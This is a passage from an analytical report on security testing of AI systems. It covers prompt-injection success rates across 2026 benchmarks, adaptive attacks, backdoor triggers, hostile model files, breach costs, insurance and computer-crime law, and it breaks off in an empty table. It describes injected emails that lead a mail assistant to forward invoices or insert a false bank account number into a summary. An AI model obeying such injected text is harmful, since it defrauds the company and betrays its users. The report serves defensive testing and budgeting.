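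The best part of the proposal is this guard against counting every mistake as a penetration, because language models make many mistakes even when no one is attacking them. But one clean run is not enough to separate an attack's effect from the model's ordinary unreliability. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trains web agents against prompt injection in a simulated web, compares 9,449 pairs of runs on the same task, one clean and one under attack. In 29.1% of the pairs, the agent did well in the clean run and badly under attack. In 5.5%, it did badly in the clean run and well under attack, presumably by chance, since the attack was not designed to help. Chance alone would make the two kinds of change about equally common, so the attack probably caused most of the 29.1%, but not all of it.

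The proposal also depends heavily on how the company states its objectives. If the security team writes only that an analyst must confirm every downgrade, an analyst who is misled by a summary and clicks "confirm" has met the objective, even though the attack succeeded. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend testing human approval like any other control. Their own objective, which refers to "sufficient evidence", is better but still open to interpretation. Missing objectives are a bigger problem, because the tester may see the harm but have no agreed reason to report it.

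The formal definition given by Allahbakhsh and colleagues does not fully cover conventional penetration, which they call a special case of it. If a model file opens a remote shell when an engineer loads it, a stranger gains control of her machine while the classifier goes on giving correct answers. The attacker has not induced any behaviour that the model governs, so the attack falls outside the definition, although the surrounding discussion makes it clear that they meant to include it. The company should keep the old criterion, control over a resource, and add the new one, inducing behaviour that the model governs.

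Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a framework and illustrate it with a hypothetical example. They didn't test a real assistant or check whether their method finds more problems than a conventional test. They also don't say how many trials are enough, which matters a great deal for prompt injection.

### Tests for malware, adversarial inputs and altered models

The test for malware in a model file is the closest of the three to ordinary security practice. Engineers scan the file without running it, then load it on an isolated machine and record what it does. They should use the same library and settings as on the real host, and run a prediction as well as load the file, since hostile code may run at only one of those steps. If the file contacts an unexpected server even once, that is enough to reject it. A pass is weaker evidence, because scanners miss some hostile files and the code may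 run only on a date or input that the test didn't include. Neither the scan nor the isolated run tests whether the model's answers are right.

For adversarial inputs, the tester needs to search for the worst case. The company would give her the classifier, including its weights, and ask her to alter a piece of malware so that it still works but the classifier labels it clean. Her report should state which changes she allowed herself, how many queries she made and how long she searched. One working file proves that the attack is possible, but other parts of the mail system may still stop it before it reaches an employee, so she should also send it through the whole system, as the researchers did in the Gmail study.

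If a tester finds no input that fools the classifier, the classifier may be robust or the search may be poor. The tester can check the search by running it against an older, undefended version of the classifier. If it finds nothing there either, the result is very little evidence about the new version. Even a good search leaves other kinds of change untested, so a classifier that withstands edits to comments may still fail when the attacker repackages the whole program.

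Testing for an altered model requires checking where the model came from as well as what it does. The engineers compare the file with a trusted copy, including its graph and any prompt template, and find out who trained the model and on what data. A matching checksum doesn't rule out a dishonest supplier or poisoned training data. The engineers then search for backdoor triggers, because ordinary test files will almost never contain a rare one. To measure how well the search works, they can plant backdoors of their own in copies of the model. If the search finds seven out of ten, they know roughly how far to trust a clean result for backdoors of that kind, but they still know little about other kinds.

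To test for prompt injection, the tester attacks the assistant as the company uses it, with the same tools, permissions and mail, and revises the injected text after each failure. She needs to vary the goal of the attack as well as the wording. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) argues that resistance to the attack goals in a test doesn't establish resistance to others, especially those close to what the user asked for. An assistant might refuse every instruction to forward invoices, yet follow one to change the bank account number in an otherwise accurate summary of a supplier's mail. A tester who only reworded the instruction to forward invoices would miss this.

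### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose the tester sends the assistant 300 emails and none of them works. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

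So a success rate of about 1% is still compatible with the test at the usual 95% confidence level. After $n$ failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is approximately $3/n$.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but sending mail is cheap. An attacker who makes 500 attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

The company could pass a test of 300 attempts and still be almost certain to fall to an attacker who makes 500. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 29,200 failed attempts in a row. For most companies, it would be cheaper to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and limit what it can do.

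### Why the attempts are not independent

A tester's 300 attempts can easily provide much less information than 300 independent ones. Suppose she writes 30 emails and sends each ten times. If the wording almost entirely determines the result, she has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%. A large number of successes can mislead in the same way. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a bigger collection of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated.

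Successful attacks also tend to cluster in particular situations. Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document on safety tests that it published with the model in July 2026. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. All of them were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. If the successes had been scattered at random, they would have occurred in about nine scenarios. The average is therefore far too low for a company that uses its assistant in situations like the vulnerable scenario, and probably too high for one whose use resembles the other scenarios.

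An adaptive attacker violates the independence assumption in a more damaging way, because he can learn from each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks with up to 64 attempts per task, starting with a fixed injection and then revising it. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed on about 27% of tasks, or fewer if some tasks were harder than others. The revised attacks succeeded on 65.23%. Against Kimi K2, an open-weight model, they succeeded on 95.41%, compared with about 31% expected from independent attempts. The attacks must have improved as the attacker learned from the agents' responses.

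Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception. Its starting rate was higher, at 2.05%. At that rate, we would expect the attacker to succeed on about 73% of tasks within 64 attempts, but the actual figure was only 30.66%, probably because Sonnet resisted on many tasks however often the attacker tried. GPT-5.5 did better than Sonnet on the fixed injections but much worse on the revised ones, so the success rate of a single fixed attack is a poor guide even to which model is safer.

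Defences that pass a fixed set of attacks often fail against an attacker who adapts to them, so *AutoPI* (2026) describes a score on a fixed set as robustness to "a frozen distribution". But an adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injection, reports an adaptive attack on its own model in which the attacking program received no signal for telling better attempts from worse ones. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to attacks chosen in advance. More developers should limit their claims in this way when an adaptive test is uninformative.

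Real attackers have disadvantages that testers don't. Anthropic points out that they usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This is a fair objection to treating test results as forecasts, but it is weaker when anyone can buy the assistant. An attacker can then practise on his own copy, where the company will never see his failures, and send only the email that worked.

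### Resistance to prompt injection in 2026

Published results differ in how many attempts the attacker gets and in whether the tester counts attempts, scenarios or tasks. Anthropic reports several of these figures, some of them from a benchmark it built with the security company Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other developers. The benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models in this competition, and that every model failed at least once. For the benchmark, the developers set 28 new scenarios and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

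Gray Swan also publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers many developers' models and had 78 model reports by late 2026. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its figures for prompt injection within 15 attacks, while *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) allowed the attacker many more queries.

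| Source and test | Model | Attempts allowed | Unit counted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 1 / 15 | chance of at least one success | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 / 15 | chance of at least one success | 3.1% / 20.0% |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | attempts / scenarios | 0.56% / 13 of 40 |
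| Anthropic, computer use | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | attempts / scenarios | 0.54% / 1 of 14 |
| Anthropic, web browser | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | attempts / scenarios | 3.70% / 11 of 129 |
| Anthropic, web browser with added safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | attempts / scenarios | 0% / 0 of 129 |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | up to 64 per task | tasks | 30.66% |
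| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | up to 64 per task | tasks | 65.23% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | models' failures within the limit | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | models' failures within the limit | 94.3% |
| *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 queries / full budget | attacks | 13% / 34% |

The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended thinking, in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts. They exclude the extra layers that Anthropic's products put around the model, except in the row with added safeguards.

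Attack success rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are measured per attempt or per scenario. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker got through in nearly a third of the scenarios. The per-attempt rate might matter to a company that expects one careless attack, but a company that expects a persistent attacker should look at the per-scenario rate. If a developer publishes only one rate, a buyer can't calculate the other, because it depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios.

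The measured success rate also depends on the attack goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker succeeded on 40.57% of tasks against Sonnet 5 when the goal was only to influence the agent's answer, but on 7.90% when the agent had to change something in an application. In Anthropic's browser test, attackers succeeded in 9 of 129 scenarios against the same model, or 7%. The two tests allowed different numbers of attempts, so the similarity between 7.90% and 7% may be a coincidence, but much of the gap between 7% and 30.66% could come from the tests' different definitions of success.

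Gemini 4 Argon failed in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks in one test, but in 13% within 150 queries and 34% with the full budget in another. The extra attempts alone could explain the gap between 2.3% and 13%. If we treat each group of 15 attacks as independent, a 2.3% failure rate becomes about 21% after 150 attacks. This comparison is rough because the tests used different scenarios. Argon was still the most robust model in the test with the larger budget.

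The best-known claim of 2026 is probably that Anthropic's browser safeguards stopped every attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts it with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. With thinking on, all 1,290 attack attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.23%. But each scenario had ten attempts, and the computer-use results show that success can depend strongly on the scenario. Counting scenarios instead of attempts raises the limit to about 2.3%. This is a very good result, but it doesn't show that browser agents are safe from prompt injection, and it applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

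Other evidence also suggests progress. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. The safeguards available then reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. In July, attackers broke Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts. Anthropic ran both tests and may have changed the scenarios in between, so the results are not strictly comparable.

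In the coding test, the attacking program had practised on the same 40 scenarios, which favours the attacker, but against earlier models, which favours Opus 5. Anthropic tested the public versions of other developers' models, which may have had their own safeguards. VentureBeat observes that the system card for the earlier Opus 4.8 breaks results down by surface, such as coding or browsing, and that other developers' reports don't. Independent tests are therefore especially valuable, though Gray Swan is not fully independent of the industry. It says that it funds its public evaluations itself, but it developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, and Anthropic uses its attack software. Even so, Nvidia's Nemotron has the worst injection score in the table. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model. A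 company that hosts such a model itself would therefore probably need to add its own protection.

### Retesting after a fix

When a programmer corrects a database query that allowed SQL injection, the tester repeats the original attack and a few variations. If the code now uses a parameterised query, she can also read it and see why the attacks fail. After a developer trains a language model to ignore a hostile email, nobody can read the model's weights in this way, so the tester can only measure how often attacks succeed and compare that rate with the rate before training.

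Suppose an attack email worked in one of every five runs before the fix. If the fix did nothing, ten more attempts would still all fail about 11% of the time, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. The tester needs 14 failures in a row before that probability falls below 5%, and 59 before she can say with 95% confidence that the email's success rate is now below 5%. The retest also needs new attacks, with as many attempts as the first test allowed, because the model may have learned to recognise this email's wording and still follow the same instruction in different words.

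The retest should also use a different attacker if possible. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses so that the company can fix them before wider release. This lets developers test on a scale human testers can't match. But if the same attacker supplies the training examples and runs the retest, a good result may show only that the model has learned to resist that attacker.

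How much retraining helps can vary a good deal between attackers. *AdvSim2Real* compared an original agent with a retrained one on tasks that each had completed without an attack. Against three versions of an automated attacker, the original agent failed in 39.8%, 42.4% and 46.0% of cases, and the retrained one in 30.6%, 39.1% and 37.2%. Retraining clearly helped against the first and third versions but barely against the second, and the retrained agent still failed in about a third of cases. More training does not always help. Zorz reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

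The retest has to include ordinary work as well as attacks. An assistant that refuses to read any mail from outside the company would pass every injection test but be useless. The tester should run the same ordinary tasks before and after the fix, so that the company can see how much the fix has reduced the assistant's ability to do them.

Retraining creates a similar problem for the attachment classifier. The altered file that used to fool it will probably fail now, especially if the engineers included it in the new training data. The tester has to search again, using the new weights. After removing a backdoor, she can put the known trigger on many files and check that it doesn't change how the classifier treats them. If the engineers replaced the model with a trusted copy, comparing the installed file with that copy is simpler and more reliable, provided the copy is clean. The work after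 a hostile model file is the most conventional, because the engineers have to check the host for anything the code installed and change the passwords it could have read.

For the mail assistant, the easiest fix to retest is one that doesn't depend on the model. If the software blocks mail to outside addresses until an employee approves it, the tester can send the request directly to the software without persuading the model to write it. If the software refuses, she knows the rule works whatever the model writes, at least on the route she tested. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn that such limits reduce the impact of an attack without removing the attacker's influence, so the stranger's mail could still distort a summary, which the company should test separately.

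A passing result also goes out of date. The company rents the assistant's model, so the provider may replace it even when the company's code stays the same. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after changes to the model, the prompts, the document collection or the tools. The company can save every attack that has worked and rerun them all after each change to catch old weaknesses that have come back, but it would still need a tester to look for new ones.

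## What the classification changes in budgets and responsibility

Whether to pay for the fixes a tester recommends, and which team should make them, depends partly on what the person deciding thinks an "AI attack" is. Surveys suggest that many practitioners do not clearly distinguish attacks on a model's logic from ordinary security problems.

### What practitioners knew before 2023

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports a Microsoft team's interviews with 28 organisations. At each one, the team spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but they still focused on traditional security. One analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and called adversarial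 machine learning "futuristic". Only five organisations had a working knowledge of the field, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones.

Ten of the 28 organisations worked in cybersecurity, so the sample probably knew more than the average company. The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning and two chose adversarial examples, but none chose an attack through software dependencies or the supply chain, which is how a hostile model file would reach them. Each organisation could choose only one attack, so some may still have worried about suppliers.

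*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) examines this confusion more closely. It draws on interviews with 15 people at European start-ups, who were asked to draw their machine-learning systems and mark the threats. One participant began by discussing adversarial inputs and ended with the keys an attacker would need, which is a question of access control. Another heard "backdoor" and thought of malicious Python modules. Both concerns were reasonable, but an attacker can email an attachment to a classifier without a key, and checking every Python module will not reveal a backdoor learned from poisoned data.

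The participants also took ordinary security threats more seriously than attacks on their models. Thirteen mentioned an ordinary defence such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that makes attacks on a model harder, but they had often introduced it for another reason. Having people check the data, for example, was meant to improve its quality. Seven doubted that anyone would have the motive or the ability to attack their models, and four thought the problem was somebody else's responsibility.

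For a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning, three with adversarial inputs and two with poisoned data. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data sabotaged the labels because they feared that automation would replace them. Six other respondents described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave answers too vague to classify.

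Two of the five are uncertain because they concerned autonomous vehicles that had misread images, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose. Without those two, about 2% of the sample had seen an attack on a model. If all nine vague answers also described attacks on models, the share would be 10%. Another respondent described a malware detector that got worse after retraining because a badly configured filter had let one family of malware dominate the new data. The example company retrains its attachment classifier on incoming mail, so the same thing could happen there, and its engineers might easily report it as poisoning.

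### What has changed since

Recent surveys include many more questions about AI, but few test whether respondents can tell one class of attack from another. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It found that professionals with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, with no such link for a background in machine learning. The survey covered only 12 people, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. The p-value was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for machine learning, so the contrast depends on the 0.05 cut-off and is very weak evidence of a real difference.

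There is better evidence that companies have started to check their AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly, but only 37% had a process for evaluating AI's security. In the Forum's 2026 edition, 64% had one. However, a process can mean a questionnaire for suppliers, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone looks for backdoors.

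IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that more than half of the breached organisations it studied plan to invest in tools for AI security and governance, an 88% increase in a year. Yet the share without policies for managing AI rose from 63% to 68%, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Companies evidently take the subject more seriously than they did in 2020, but these figures don't show that they have become better at separating the classes. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still warns, citing earlier research, that people who confuse the two fields may overestimate how well established security measures can protect a model.

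### How often each class causes loss

A company would ideally multiply the yearly chance of each attack by its average cost, but nobody publishes reliable figures for this. The AI Incident Database, in which Apruzzese and colleagues found no case of adversarial examples, depends on what journalists, users and researchers submit. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 incidents in the database to 47 AI vendors, but the database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation, so 320 is not a count of attacks. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 has categories for malware and ransomware but none for adversarial inputs or prompt injection, so a victim of either would have to report it under another category.

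*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds an extensive academic literature on attacks against AI agents but relatively few documented incidents. It considers these attacks currently rare but recommends preparing for them because of the damage they could do.

The most useful breakdown by class comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen per cent, or about 78, said the breach involved an AI model or application. These organisations could name more than one type of incident.

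| Type of incident | Share of organisations with an AI incident | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, including apps and plug-ins | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Evasion | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

With 78 organisations, the 95% margin of error on the figure for prompt injection is about eight percentage points either way, so the order of the last three rows could easily be due to chance. The supply-chain row doesn't show how many cases involved a malicious model file, because it also includes compromised apps and APIs.

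The figure for model inversion is surprisingly high. Strictly speaking, inversion means reconstructing a model's training data from its answers, which is hard to do and to notice. Some respondents may have used the term for any data leak through an AI system, much as the start-up employee used "backdoor" for a Python module.

The study also covers only breaches in which organisations lost records, so it would not include a car that misreads a road sign. Malware that fooled a classifier and then stole customer data might be recorded as phishing, because that is what the victim saw. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the figures can't be used to estimate the yearly chance of one.

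IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* covers 602 organisations and breaches from March 2025 to February 2026. The share reporting an AI-related breach rose from 13% in the previous edition to 21%, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The rise is too large to attribute to chance if the samples are comparable, though wider use of AI may explain part of it. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026).

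Inversion cost an average of $6.07 million and prompt injection $5.89 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches. IBM's summary doesn't give the number of cases behind either average. If prompt injection made up the same share of AI incidents as in the previous year, its average would come from about 21 organisations, and replacing one $5 million breach with a $30 million one would raise it by $1.2 million. In the 2025 report, attacks on AI systems cost an average of $4.46 million, almost the same as other breaches. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million in 2026 and the rest $4.70 million. Because this gap appeared in only one of the two years, it is weak evidence that next year's will be similar.

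Ponemon collected the data, but IBM paid for the study, analysed the results and sells security products, some of which it advertises beside these figures. IBM's commercial interest affects which figures it promotes, though it doesn't make them wrong. The headline that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled" is mostly about deepfakes and AI-written malware, which are attacks that used AI as a tool. A manager who read only the headline could spend money protecting models that nobody had attacked.

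Some vendors' figures have much weaker support. In *Prompt injection to deepfakes*, Shivam repeats an estimate from the security company Lakera that prompt injection caused $2.3 billion in losses worldwide in 2025. He doesn't explain how Lakera counted them, and Lakera sells protection against prompt injection. At IBM's average cost per breach, the total would equal about 390 breaches. That is possible, but a company should not base a budget on the estimate.

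### A budget for the example company

Suppose the company with the attachment classifier and the mail assistant estimates its yearly losses as follows. The dollar amounts and percentages in this budget are invented.

| Class | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Malicious model files | $100,000 |
| Adversarial inputs | $300,000 |
| Prompt injection | $400,000 |

A vendor offers a scanner for model files that would prevent 80% of the losses from hostile files. If $L_i$ is the expected loss from class $i$ and $r_i$ is the share that a product removes, the yearly saving is

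$$\sum_i r_iL_i = 0.8 \times 100{,}000 + 0 \times 300{,}000 + 0 \times 400{,}000 = 80{,}000.$$

A manager who thinks the scanner stops 80% of all "AI attacks" would expect it to save $0.8 \times 800{,}000 = \$640{,}000$. If the scanner costs $60,000 a year, buying it still gains the company $20,000, but the manager would have accepted ten times the price. The manager would also believe that only $160,000 of expected losses remained, when the true figure is $720,000, and so might turn down a request to limit the mail assistant's permissions.

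The vendor may well have measured the 80% honestly in a test on hostile model files, and the mistake could come from a single phrase in a brochure. Before buying, the manager should ask which attacks the vendor tested and apply the percentage only to losses from those attacks.

The loss estimates are a larger source of error than the arithmetic. The $400,000 for prompt injection would be right if the company had a 6.8% chance each year of a breach costing $5.89 million, the average IBM reports. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be about $118,000, and adversarial inputs would become the largest item. Because these rates are so uncertain, the company should repeat the calculation with high and low estimates and prefer measures that are worth their cost in both.

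### Who is responsible for each attack

In a sizable company, one team usually deals with malware on laptops and servers, another with application security, and a third builds the models. The team that first notices an attack may not be the one that can repair the damage.

| Attack | Who is likely to notice | Who can repair it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile code in a model file | malware team | malware team cleans the host, engineers replace the model | engineers load models on machines that nobody scans |
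| Malware adapted to the classifier | malware team | machine-learning team | the malware team cleans the laptop and never passes on the file |
| Poisoned training mail | machine-learning team | machine-learning team, with whoever runs the mail system | engineers see lower accuracy and blame a change in the mail |
| Altered computational graph | perhaps nobody | machine-learning team | the malware scan and the accuracy test both look normal |
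| Prompt injection | users or application team | application team limits permissions, provider retrains the model | the company and the provider wait for each other |

The adapted malware is probably the easiest case to overlook, because the malware team can do its own job fully by removing the program, changing the employee's passwords and closing the case. Unless somebody sends the attachment to the engineers, the classifier will let the next copy through. The altered graph is worse in one respect, because each team has a test result that appears to show that the model is sound.

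Few companies seem well placed to catch such cases. Security Management reports that only 19% of organisations in IBM's 2026 study coordinated their governance and security teams. Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that security analysts could see little of what happened inside machine-learning systems, because these systems did not send their logs to the tools analysts used. A company could fix much of this by naming one person for each model who receives reports of every related incident and has the authority to take the model out of service.

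Responsibility also passes between companies. One organisation told Kumar and colleagues that it rented its machine learning and expected the provider to make it robust. Some of the 15 participants interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) could not assure clients that their AI systems were secure, because their vendors had not assured them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, reports a consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One anonymous expert objected that this "doesn't reflect reality" and that whoever deploys a model has to manage its security.

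The objection holds for the mail assistant's permissions, since the provider didn't decide that the assistant may send invoices to outside addresses. But the company can't retrain a rented model or search its weights for a backdoor, so only the provider can take responsibility for those tasks. A contract that only makes the provider responsible for "security" leaves unsettled who is responsible for what until after an incident.

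### Malicious code and unauthorised access in insurance

Many cyber-insurance policies pay when someone gains unauthorised access to the insured company's computers or introduces malicious code. A model file that opens a remote shell meets both conditions. The malicious attachment that evades the classifier meets the second, because the malware inside it is malicious code however it got past the filter.

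It is much less clear whether the insurance covers the theft of the invoices. The stranger never logged in to anything, and the assistant had permission to read the invoices and send mail. The company could argue that he gained access through the assistant, or that his email was malicious code. The second argument depends on whether prompts are malware, which is disputed. Several million dollars may depend on the answer, so the company would have a reason to call the email malware and the insurer would have a reason to call it ordinary English text.

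New York's highest court ruled on a similar question about fraud insurance in *Universal American v. National Union* (2015). A health insurer had lost more than $18 million to false claims that providers submitted through its computer system. Its policy covered the "fraudulent entry" of data. The court held that this meant unauthorised access to the system, not false content submitted by authorised users. An insurer could use the same reasoning to deny a claim for prompt injection or poisoned training data. A prompt injection sent by email, for example, may involve no unauthorised access, because a company's mail system accepts mail from anyone.

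A federal appeals court was more generous in *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018). Fraudsters had used code to make their emails appear to come from a company's president, and an employee transferred $4.8 million. The policy covered fraudulent changes to data or "program logic", and the court found that the attack on the email system qualified. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), employees paid a criminal's account after a telephone call and an email. Another federal appeals court refused cover because it considered the email merely incidental to the payment. None of the three cases settles how a court would treat a mail assistant. The policies had different wordings, and in *Medidata* and *Apache* employees made the payments. *Universal American* is closer because the insurer's system paid most claims automatically, but it did not involve a language model following a stranger's instructions.

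Some insurers have changed their wording before a dispute could arise. In 2024, Coalition added an "AI security event" to the incidents its cyber policies cover, and AXA XL offered an extension that includes data poisoning for companies that build their own generative models. Such terms help only if the attack fits their definitions. An extension for poisoned data would not necessarily cover a supplier's edit to the model's computational graph, even though both attacks might produce the same wrong answers.

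### Whether tricking a model is a computer crime

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), by Ryan Calo and colleagues, found it unclear how far the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, covers adversarial machine learning. The paper's examples include stickers that make a driverless car misread a stop sign and make-up that defeats a shop's face recognition. If the law covers too little, some dangerous acts go unpunished and companies have less reason to protect their models, but if it covers too much, it may deter researchers from testing those models.

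One part of the CFAA concerns access to a computer without authorisation or beyond the user's authorisation. Putting a sticker on a road sign involves no access in any ordinary sense. Another part makes it a crime to transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The law defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

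Poisoning the company's classifier fits this second part fairly well, since the program no longer works as it should. The adversarial attachment is harder to place because it leaves the classifier unchanged. NIST's taxonomy classifies such an attack as an integrity violation, but that doesn't determine what "integrity" means in a statute. The British Computer Misuse Act has a similar offence covering unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data.

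In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert found that US courts disagreed about what counted as authorisation. A researcher who copied a model through its public interface or poisoned its data might therefore break the law in one part of the country but not in another. They predicted that the Supreme Court would read the law narrowly.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. The decision makes it harder to prosecute someone merely for sending strange queries to a model he is allowed to use. It probably helps someone much less if he gets an assistant to fetch invoices he was never entitled to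 see. That attack resembles SQL injection, which prosecutors have long treated as hacking, though a defence lawyer could compare it to deceiving an employee over the telephone.

Companies have begun to test such arguments. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical under the CFAA, among other claims. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical credentials to gain access and had extracted the system prompt through prompt injection. The alleged use of false credentials makes the case a poor test of whether prompt injection alone would count as hacking.

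Whether an attack on a model counts as hacking may matter little to an ordinary criminal, because anyone who steals money by deception can face fraud charges either way. It matters more to a tester who examines a model without its owner's permission and takes nothing.

### Whether separate budgets waste money

There is a good case against a separate budget for "AI attacks". SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) argues from IBM's figures that companies mostly face familiar problems with accounts, interfaces and cloud settings, which now affect a new kind of asset. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also recommends familiar measures against prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, these include an inventory of what each AI tool can reach, human approval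 for sensitive actions, and *least privilege*, which means giving every person and program only the permissions it needs. Measures like these limit several classes of attack, so a company that buys a separate product for each class may pay twice for the same protection.

The most quoted evidence is that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of all organisations in the study used such controls, so if the two figures measure the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI-related breach lacked them too. The gap is large and consistent with access controls preventing many breaches, but an organisation that has just suffered a breach is also more likely to conclude that its controls were not "proper".

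Least privilege works well against hostile model files. If the engineer loads a downloaded model on an isolated machine with no stored passwords and no internet connection, a remote shell cannot connect to the attacker, and the machine holds little worth stealing. The malware team already knows how to set up such a machine, so the company needs a rule about where engineers load models more than it needs a new budget.

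Limiting an assistant to the permissions it needs removes much of the danger from prompt injection, but an attacker can still do harm within those permissions, for example by putting a false bank account number in a summary.

Whether access controls prevent data poisoning and model tampering depends on how the attacker gets in. Access controls on the repository keep an intruder from editing the graph, but they don't protect the company from a supplier who sold it an altered model. They also don't stop strangers from poisoning the classifier by email, because anyone is allowed to send email.

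The argument for limiting privileges is weakest for adversarial inputs, because the classifier already has almost none. It only reads a file and returns a number. Limiting what employees' laptops can do reduces the harm from malware that gets through, but when a wrong answer from a bank's fraud detector releases a payment, limiting the detector's privileges would not reduce the loss. The defender has to improve the model, add a different kind of check or accept the loss.

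The repair can also require specialists even when the cause was ordinary. An intruder might use a stolen password to poison a training set. Changing the password would keep the intruder out, but the model would still produce the outputs it learned from the poisoned data. OODA Loop's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* reports that IBM's researchers class inversion and prompt injection as "behavioral attacks", distinct from exploits that compromise systems, and say these attacks extend the repair work into "trust and governance".

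The example company can put numbers on this by supposing that it tightens permissions everywhere before buying anything else. The percentages are again invented.

| Class | Loss before | Share removed by tighter permissions | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
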